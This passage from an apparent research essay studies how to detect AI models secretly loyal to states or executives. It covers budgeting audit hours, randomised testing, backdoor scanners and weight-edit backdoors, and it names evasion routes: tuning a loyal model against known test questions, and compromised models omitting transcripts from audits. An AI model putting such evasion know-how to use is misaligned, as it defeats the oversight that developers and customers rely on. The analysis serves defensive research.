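without exceeding its total. The part in brackets is the chance of catching the loyalty if it exists. When *a* is 0.02, that chance is about 2% after one hour, 63% after 50 hours and 86% after 100.

The best number of hours for each candidate is

*t* = (1/*a*) × ln(*a* × *w* / *L*)

or zero if this is negative. *L* is the value of one more hour of testing, and the company sets it so that the hours add up to the total. *L* has to be the same for every candidate who gets any hours. If an hour were worth more on the state than on the executive, the company could do better by moving an hour from one to the other.

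This example uses the four attackers scored earlier and assumes that each works for itself, so its own name is the right one to test. Dividing their scores by 0.04 gives weights of 6 for the state, 6 for the executive, 1 for the junior insider and 0.09 for the terrorist group. The table shows how 200 hours of testing would be divided among them, first with *a* at 0.02 for all four and then with tests for the executive only a tenth as effective.

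| Candidate | Weight | Hours, equally good tests | Chance of a catch | Hours, weak tests for the executive | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 6 | 96.5 | 85% | 120.1 | 91% |
| Executive | 6 | 96.5 | 85% | 49.4 | 9% |
| Junior insider | 1 | 6.9 | 13% | 30.5 | 46% |
| Terrorist group | 0.09 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If the tests are equally good for every candidate, the company should spend the first 179 hours on the state and the executive. By then the tests would have a one in six chance of missing a loyalty to either one, so each has a remaining weight of 1, the same as the junior insider's. After that, the company divides its time among all three. The terrorist group would get time only if the total exceeded about 540 hours.

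Spending all 200 hours on the state would raise the chance of catching that loyalty to 98%, but it would lower the weighted sum from 10.4 to 5.9. Dividing the hours in proportion to the weights gives a sum of about 10.3, almost as high as the formula's. Most of the gain therefore comes from splitting the hours at all, so a rough split is adequate when the weights are mostly guesswork.

The company also doesn't need to know its total budget in advance. Koopman showed that if a search fails and more effort becomes available, adding it in the best way leaves the same total effort in each place as planning for the larger amount from the start. A tester who gets another 50 hours can therefore continue from the existing plan.

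### When more hours are the wrong answer

Tests for loyalty to the executive might well be weaker than tests for loyalty to a state, because ordinary deference to him can look like loyalty. In the second half of the table, he still has the joint-highest weight and gets a quarter of the testing hours, but the company has only a 9% chance of catching a loyalty to him. If the tests were a twentieth as effective, he would get no hours.

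Reaching the 85% chance in the first half of the table would take about 965 hours on the executive alone. Improving the tests would make more sense. Doubling their effectiveness could raise the company's chance of catching the loyalty to about 31% within the same 200 hours, and would increase the weighted sum by as much as adding 69 hours of the current tests. The company could also use other defences, such as independent approval of changes to training data. A candidate's high rank is a reason for concern, but the right response may be something other than more testing hours.

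Nobody has measured *a* for any real candidate. A company could estimate it by building several model organisms loyal to the same candidate, giving them to auditors who don't know which loyalty to look for, and recording how long each search takes. If the auditors found half of the loyalties within about 35 hours, *a* would be roughly 0.02. The estimate would probably be too high for a loyalty installed by someone who had studied the company's tests.

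### Where the formula can mislead

The exponential curve is an assumption. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere and tried to do without it. Loyalty tests depart from the curve in at least two ways.

The first few hours spent on a candidate may be nearly useless, because a small sample can't separate loyalty from chance. The junior insider's seven hours might produce nothing except a false alarm. The formula only works if each hour is less useful than the one before. If the early hours are less useful than the later ones, the company should give a candidate either enough time for a conclusive test or none.

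The curve also assumes that enough testing makes detection almost certain, which may not be true of a real audit. If there is a 50% chance that a loyal model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance of catching it cannot exceed 50%. In the formula, this has the same effect as halving the candidate's weight. As with weak tests, a candidate can receive fewer hours because loyalty to it is hard to detect, even though the danger is unchanged.

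Another problem is that the plan can do badly if the weights are wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes between the chance of success calculated from the searcher's beliefs and the chance given the target's actual location. A plan can be best by the first measure but worse than another plan by the second. Suppose the invented model is loyal to the junior insider. The formula's plan would have a 13% chance of catching this, compared with 63% if each of the four candidates got 50 hours. Hong shows that no single plan can be best for every possible location of the target.

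Hong also proves that when experts disagree, making a separate plan for each expert and then combining the plans can have a higher true chance of success than the usual practice of averaging their beliefs and making one plan. A company whose security chief fears China and whose lawyers fear the founder could at least work out both plans and see how much they differ. The disagreement matters less in long searches because, under his assumptions, the true chance of finding the target approaches 100% as the search gets longer.

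### If the attacker knows the plan

An attacker who knows which loyalties a company tests for can choose a different principal. Researchers began early on to study searches for targets that try to avoid being found, in work such as *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*. A *security game* applies the idea of an adaptive opponent to guards and attackers. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it before choosing the most attractive target. The best policy usually includes some randomness, because an attacker who learns the policy by watching or through a leak still can't know the result of a future draw.

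Suppose a state could make a model loyal to its leader, which would be worth 6 to the state, or to a front company, which would be worth 3. The developer can run only one full set of tests per model, with an 80% chance of catching the loyalty it tests for. If it always tests for loyalty to the leader, the state chooses the front company and gains 3. If it tests for each half the time, the state chooses the leader, with an expected gain of 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 3.6. But if it tests for the leader 75% of the time and the front company 25%, the state can expect only 2.4 from either. This split minimizes what the state can expect to gain, even if the state knows the percentages.

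Los Angeles International Airport has used this method since 2007. Its police can't check every road and terminal at once, so they adopted ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California. It randomises the vehicle checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols through the terminals, giving more valuable targets more protection while keeping the schedule unpredictable. It's hard to know how many attacks this has deterred, since an airport without attacks might have had none anyway.

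Random checks suit loyalty tests because spreading tests thinly over every candidate can be nearly useless. Suppose there are ten plausible fronts and a company has time for two full sets of tests. If it always tests the same two, an attacker who knows which two can safely use any of the other eight. If it picks two at random, it has a 16% chance of catching a loyalty to any one of the ten. If it gives each front a fifth of a full set, the chance is only about 9% under the strict standard of evidence suited to a list of 25 candidates. The ordinary standard would raise that to about 24%, which is better than the random draw, but with many more false alarms.

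A 16% chance of detection may not deter a state, but a loyalty that has to pass from one model to the next must escape detection every time. If the company makes a fresh draw for each of four successive models, it has about a 50% chance of catching the loyalty at least once. The company should make each draw as late as it can and tell few people, because an insider who sees the schedule can plan around it.

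Every candidate on the list should therefore have some chance of being chosen for a full test of whether the model is loyal to them. For each of hundreds of engineers, that chance would be tiny, so a better minimum is a set of tests that don't require naming a candidate, such as checking whether a model interferes with the training of its successor.

### A plan in three tiers

The table gives a testing plan, based on these results, for a company that builds a leading model. Assigning the candidates is a matter of judgement, and the assignments would differ for a foreign ministry or a bank.

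| Tier | Candidates | What testers do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leaders of the states with the strongest motives; the company's most senior executives | Full tests with several controls, then new tests to confirm any positive result | Every important model |
| Second | Known fronts, other governments, large suppliers and investors | The same full tests for a few, drawn at random with higher odds for the more worrying | A fresh draw for every important model |
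| Third | Engineers, terrorist groups, actors nobody has thought of | Tests that need no name, plus strict control of who can change data and weights | Tests for every important model; control all the time |

A sensible plan would reserve perhaps a tenth of the testing hours for following up unexpected results. If a test in the second tier comes back positive, the company could then investigate at once without cancelling its tests for loyalty to a state.

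Anyone using this plan should revise it at regular intervals and whenever something important changes, most clearly after a breach. Suppose the company finds that a state's hackers entered its training systems, and triples that state's weight from 6 to 18. If the tests are equally good for every candidate, the state's hours rise from 96.5 to about 127, the executive's fall to about 73, and the junior insider gets none. The state gains only about 31 hours because the formula uses the logarithm of the weight. The breach should change the *kind* of checking more than the amount. If the hackers reached the training data, investigators should search the data they could have altered. If they reached only the finished model, comparing it with a protected copy would be faster than testing it through conversation.

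Military deployment is another reason to revise the plan. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They expect wider government use to attract attackers, and suggest that North Korea would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in AI agents if it learned that the US government was using them for routine paperwork. When a model goes to a military customer, testers should give more weight to that country's rivals and add situations missing from civilian tests, such as choosing targets or assessing an enemy's strength. If the developer trains a special version for the customer, earlier tests of the civilian version don't show whether the new one is loyal to anyone.

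The most important event is a decision to let a model work on its successors, because this raises the harm from nearly every loyalty. If all the weights rise by the same factor, the formula divides the hours as before, so the main response should be more testing in total, which the company should finish before the model gets access. Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes giving a deliberately loyal model a simulated development process and watching what it tries to do. Testers could then put the model they are testing through the same simulation and look for similar behaviour, such as unusual attempts to select the training data.

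### Defences that need no name

Time spent testing for loyalty to named candidates could instead go to defences that work whoever the model is loyal to. Banerjee and Aarne sort defences into four layers: securing the systems that build and run a model, auditing its training data, auditing the model itself, and *AI control*, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions on the assumption that it might be disloyal. Of these defences, only some of the model audits require testers to name a suspect. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four layers badly underdeveloped.

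A backdoor scanner is the most direct alternative to a named test, because it searches a finished model for hidden triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one released that February. The scanner relies on three signs. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that an attacker used to poison them. The trigger draws unusual attention within the model, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the model's answers much more predictable. Backdoored models often respond to partial or garbled versions of the trigger, so a scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by these signs.

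Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. Using it requires the model's files but no knowledge of the backdoor, so customers who can only reach a model through a company's website can't use it. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. A model that judges for itself when and how to help a government would have no fixed response, so it may be missed too.

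An outside experiment supports this doubt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, a broad condition rather than a set phrase. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether the poisoned material would surface. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. This tested only one of the scanner's premises, but a loyalty that depends on a type of situation would probably be just as hard to find this way.

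Other scanners examine the weights directly. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in its tests on small models. It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). A correction removed those false alarms, but companies train their models in many different ways, and a scanner adjusted to one way may wrongly flag a clean model trained in another.

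### What comparing weights can prove

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker with access to a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons, without retraining it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the altered models behaved normally in standard safety evaluations until the trigger appeared. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

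*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper behind this work, measured how well auditors could spot such edits without an original to compare against. Two AI auditors examined 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. A simpler statistical detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones.

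Those are good results for a first attempt, but if 1% of models in use had such an edit, only about 9% of the models the detector flagged would be compromised. The edited models were also all variants of three originals, made with the same technique. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for everyday use. The paper gives rates for its own experiments, but it doesn't answer his other objection, that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits by an attacker who designed around it.

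Comparing a model's weights with the original weights is much more reliable. If the two files are identical, nobody has altered the model since the original was saved. If they differ, the pattern of changes can help identify a backdoor. According to Help Net Security, ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, while an implanted backdoor of this kind changes a few by a lot. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with the one it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. This would catch a state that swapped a finished model for its own version, or an engineer who edited one after its final approval.

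Comparing a model with a trusted copy can't show that the original was loyal to nobody. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the company saved the copy, both versions could contain the loyalty and match perfectly. If the attacker instead added the loyalty later through further training, the changes would probably be broad and slight, like those from legitimate training. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models learned from tens of thousands of examples, so comparison would be poorly suited to detecting them. Comparison also can't identify the principal, although investigators could use a suspicious edit to decide which access logs to read.

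Digital signatures have a similar limit. A developer can attach a signed record of where a model came from and how it was trained, and a customer can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since. But as *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges, these checks don't show that the model is safe. If a chief executive orders tampering and then has the company sign the result, the signature will be genuine.

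If a company records where each training document came from and who changed it, it can investigate a poisoned dataset even when the poisoned documents look normal. A customer can also give the same request to models from several developers, and look more closely if only one model favours a particular supplier. Neither method is fully reliable, since an approved source may be compromised and models can disagree for harmless reasons.

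The company should fund these defences before a long programme of named tests, because they cover hundreds of engineers and principals whom nobody has thought of. They also change how the company should divide its testing hours. Suppose that verified model weights and good data records halve the chance that other defences miss an attack by the state, but don't change that chance for the executive, who can authorise changes to both. The state's weight in the allocation then falls from 6 to 3. With equally good tests, its share of the 200 hours drops from 96.5 to about 73, while the executive's rises to about 108 and the junior insider's to about 18.

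## Who should do the ranking and testing when developers and governments are candidates?

An executive who can authorise changes to a model's training data may also be able to decide who audits the model, how long the audit lasts and who reads the result. If the model were secretly loyal to him, he could steer the audit away from himself without falsifying anything, either by leaving his name off the list of candidates or by spending the whole budget on testing for loyalty to China, which few colleagues would question. His staff might leave him off without being told to, because few people want to tell their employer that he is a suspect.

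Governments have the same conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours an AI company or a foreign power, but no such incentive to look for hidden objectives that favour its own officials. One of its examples is a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the actor it serves. An agency would probably be less keen to find that flaw if the actor were its own director than if it were a contractor.

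This argument is strongest for the people at the top while they are in office. Agencies within the executive branch have different interests, and many of their staff serve under presidents of both parties. A new administration would also have good reason to test the models its predecessor bought. But that test might come years too late, and a new president would have little reason to look for loyalty to the presidency itself.

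### Which attackers Anthropic's policies cover

A company's list of attackers can leave out the people who matter most for secret loyalties. In May 2025, Anthropic named the groups that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models, should stop from stealing model weights. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers many more groups, but as a recommendation to the whole industry for when AI can automate AI research.

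| Actor | Security standard, May 2025 | Industry-wide recommendation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| States using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | Covered | Covered |
| States that "specifically target us" | Excluded | Covered, including "top-tier states" |
| About ten other groups with a state's resources | Excluded | Covered |
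| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | Excluded | Covered, "up to and including the company's CEO" |
| Employees working for a state | Excluded | Covered |
| The company's own AI systems | Not listed | Covered |

In its 2025 standard, Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders as employees with access to these systems, regardless of their skill. This definition probably included most of the engineers who could install a secret loyalty. The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026).

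Anthropic explained in its change log that it made the wider exclusion because the danger at that level was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and the few employees capable of stealing one would add little to that danger. This is a reasonable argument about theft, but it doesn't apply to secret loyalties, where one employee with the right access might be enough. The 2025 list still matters because Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

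The 2026 recommendation is a much better starting point for a loyalty ranking. It covers insiders with the highest level of access, the less restricted tools that staff use internally, and unauthorised changes to models. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It also says that members of a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights. Such a regime might make a rival company less likely to steal a model, but it wouldn't stop an executive from making his own company's model loyal to him.

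Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The search would also look for training data that conflicts with the company's published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. This could uncover evidence of a planted loyalty. However, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", and the policy doesn't specify who would receive a warning about the chief executive.

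The policy never mentions secret loyalties by name. It comes closest when it recommends that developers make a strong argument that either nobody has given their models dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident, or the models probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe on their own. A developer could meet the second condition without ruling out a loyalty. For example, a model that slanted its advice in the founder's favour might never cause a catastrophe on its own, but it could help him gain control of the company.

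### Who approves the findings

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, approve each report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust need to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers.

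This arrangement gives the chief executive the final decision on whether an audit for loyalty to him was good enough. Anthropic isn't unusual in leaving such decisions to senior people. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees among those who make the most consequential decisions at leading AI companies.

Staff can report breaches of Anthropic's policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all breach reports. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance did. This access may be a useful safeguard, since any of these employees could notice that an audit had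 tested for loyalty to several foreign leaders but to nobody at the company.

Anthropic's outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI companies. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

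But the reviewers assess the risk report, and the policy doesn't promise them access to the model. A reviewer could object that nobody had tested for loyalty to the chief executive, but might not be able to run the test. The review is compulsory only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, though the trust can ask for one at any time. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

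AI systems have a conflict of interest too. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents already create tests for other models and summarise, filter and analyse the results. An honest executive could approve a misleading report because a compromised model had left out the worrying transcripts. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may manipulate key evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment. A developer should therefore give human auditors a random sample of transcripts, including ones no AI has flagged.

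### What the companies' own tests measure

The best-known company tests for bias are about politics. Roytburg (2025) reported one result in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, and Banerjee and Aarne note that OpenAI has also built internal tests for political bias. A good score on such a test provides little evidence about loyalty to the developer. A model could treat both main American parties fairly and still hide a chief executive's conflict of interest from the board. Finke and Casper compared how models treat their own developers' scandals, which is closer to what an auditor needs, though they didn't cover individual executives.

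Risk reports focus on a different problem, which is whether a model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its case against sabotage partly on experience with earlier models and on the incentives that training creates. These are good reasons to doubt that a model has become misaligned by accident, but they are much weaker evidence against a deliberate loyalty, because an attacker would have added something that the company's normal training wouldn't produce. The report also relies on an alignment assessment, which could catch a loyalty if its tests happened to involve the actor the model was loyal to.

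Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the next edition, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safety classifiers that lasted eleven months. These disclosures are some evidence that an internal process can produce unwelcome findings. But it is much easier for a company to admit a technical failure than to publish evidence against its own chief executive.

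A risk report would be more useful to outsiders if it briefly described the company's loyalty tests, including which kinds of principal they covered, how many conversations were used for each, what controls the company chose and who scored the answers. Readers could then estimate how large a bias the tests might have missed and see whether the company had left out its own leaders.

### Five ways to divide the work

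Each of the main proposals takes control away from one candidate and leaves it with another.

| Arrangement | Guards best against | Who keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors independent of the developer | The developer's executives and staff | Whoever chooses, pays and admits the auditors |
| Testing tools from another source | A developer whose own tools are compromised | The supplier of the tools |
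| Models from several suppliers | The executives of any one supplier | The buyer, often a government |
| Access rules that bind executives | Executives and lone engineers | Whoever can change the rules |
| Government red teams | Foreign states, and executives to some extent | The government's own leaders |

**Independent auditors** need a lot of access to be useful. Forethought wants them to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. It points out that in Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' auditing game, only the teams with the training data found the hidden objective. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team carry out the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one. That is better than nothing, but employees of one of the candidates would then be doing the deeper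 audit.

Auditors can also query confidential data through an AI system that answers questions without revealing the data. That system shouldn't be the model under investigation or one closely related to it, since either might protect the same principal. An auditor who hopes the chief executive will rehire them has a reason to leave the executive off the list of candidates, so the board or an outside body should choose the auditor and set the fee.

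**Testing tools from another source** matter because an attacker who can tamper with a model may also be able to tamper with the tools that check it. In a 2026 experiment, Bowers and others planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with 32 poisoned examples. Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger used, comes from Anthropic. A ministry testing Claude for loyalty to Anthropic's leaders could still use Petri's method, but it should have another company's model hold the conversations and judge the answers.

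Using several suppliers makes it harder for one executive to control all the AI a government uses. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider, but warns that the products could still share a weakness if their makers all used AI from the same project to develop them. A buyer needs to ask which models helped to write the code and prepare the training data for each product. Having several suppliers doesn't help much against the buyer's own leaders, who could demand that all of them build in the same loyalty.

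**Access rules that bind executives** would make a loyalty harder to install. Forethought proposes giving different teams control of different stages of development, so that one team writes the rules for a model's behaviour and another turns them into training data. Several people would review all the code. Two of them could still conspire, and a determined leader could abolish the access rules.

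Forethought accepts this, but argues that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. For example, a contract between a company and a government could forbid the company to change its access rules without notice, and neither side could rewrite the contract alone. This would give the government some influence over the company's executive, and give the executive a reason to object if the government asked for models secretly loyal to it. The contract would not work as a safeguard if the executive and the government were working together.

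**Government red teams** have skills a company may lack. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies attack AI companies' systems as a test, while private security firms try to poison the companies' models. Intelligence agencies probably know best how a foreign service would break in. But they would learn where each company is weak, and they work for a government that is a candidate. A European customer might reasonably trust an American red team's findings about China but still want a separate test for loyalty to the US government.

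Findings about a company's leaders could also become political. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this could happen with government assessments of ideological bias, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. A loyalty test with matched controls involves less judgement. But if a president had quarrelled with a chief executive, many people would distrust a government finding that the company's model was loyal to that executive. The same finding would be much harder to dismiss if it came from both a government team and an independent auditor.

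### Matching testers to candidates

A sensible rule is to have the test for loyalty to each candidate run by someone whom that loyalty would harm. A company has good reason to test for loyalty to foreign states, because it would ruin the company's reputation if someone else found it first. A government that buys the model has good reason to test for loyalty to the company's executives. The best tester for loyalty to the government's own leaders might be an auditor appointed by the legislature with the opposition's agreement. An allied government's AI institute could also run that test, but it might hesitate to accuse an ally it depends on.

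None of these bodies should be able to remove a name from the ranking, but each should be able to add a few. If five bodies each added three candidates, testing for the extra 15 would take about 5,900 conversations at the ordinary standard of evidence used in the hospital example. A large developer could run that many, and it would no longer matter much if one body wanted to protect somebody.

The findings should also go to more than one recipient. Suppose an audit has a 60% chance of finding a loyalty to the chief executive, and he has a 50% chance of suppressing a report that goes to a single recipient. The chance that the finding gets out is 30%. If the report goes to three recipients and he has an independent 50% chance of suppressing it at each, the chance that it gets out rises to 52.5%. Three board members who owe him their seats wouldn't be independent, but a board member, a government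 agency and a legislative committee might be.

Forethought proposes sharing sensitive information about safeguards with a significant number of the company's employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set minimum requirements for what companies disclose about handing research to AI. They object that companies now report voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. The requirements could easily cover who carried out an audit and who could overrule it. But if companies reported only to that agency, nobody outside the executive branch could tell whether the agency had ignored a model's secret loyalty to that branch's leaders.

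### Should the ranking be public?

Publishing the ranking would let outsiders check it. Customers could see whether a developer had tested its models for loyalty to its own founder and, if they were foreign buyers, to its home government. Publication might also deter an executive from planting a secret loyalty if he learned that every important model would be tested for loyalty to him.

One objection to publication is that attackers would learn where the gaps are. Anthropic accepted this risk with its 2025 standard, which publicly excluded states that target the company specifically. That exclusion probably revealed little that a capable intelligence service couldn't have guessed. A full list of candidate principals would be more useful to an attacker, who could look for a front company that wasn't on it.

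Random testing removes much of this danger because it works even if attackers know the odds, as long as they don't know which test the developer will run next. A developer could therefore publish how it chooses candidates and roughly how often it tests for each kind, but keep the results of the random draws and the names of suspected fronts secret.

States may take offence at being named, and a company could lose customers or licences in a country it ranked highly. It could reduce the offence by publishing a rule for choosing states instead of a list of names. For instance, it might test for loyalty to the leaders of every country where it has staff, data centres or large government contracts, and of every country with advanced hacking capabilities. This rule would automatically include the company's home government, so its inclusion wouldn't look like an accusation. The same approach works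 for executives if the rule covers whoever holds the five most senior posts.

A company could keep the parts of its ranking that must stay secret hidden and still prove later what it had decided. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of a model's weights in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has changed the weights. A company could similarly publish only a fingerprint of its ranking, after adding random text to the document so that nobody could identify it by guessing likely lists. A year later it would release the document, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. People would have to wait a year to find out if the chief executive's name was missing, but attackers would learn only where the gaps had been.

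The test questions need to stay secret longer than the ranking. An attacker who had the questions could keep adjusting a secretly loyal model until it passed, and a developer could train its next model to answer them well without removing the loyalty. Auditors should keep them from the developer's staff as well as the public, at least until they have written new ones.
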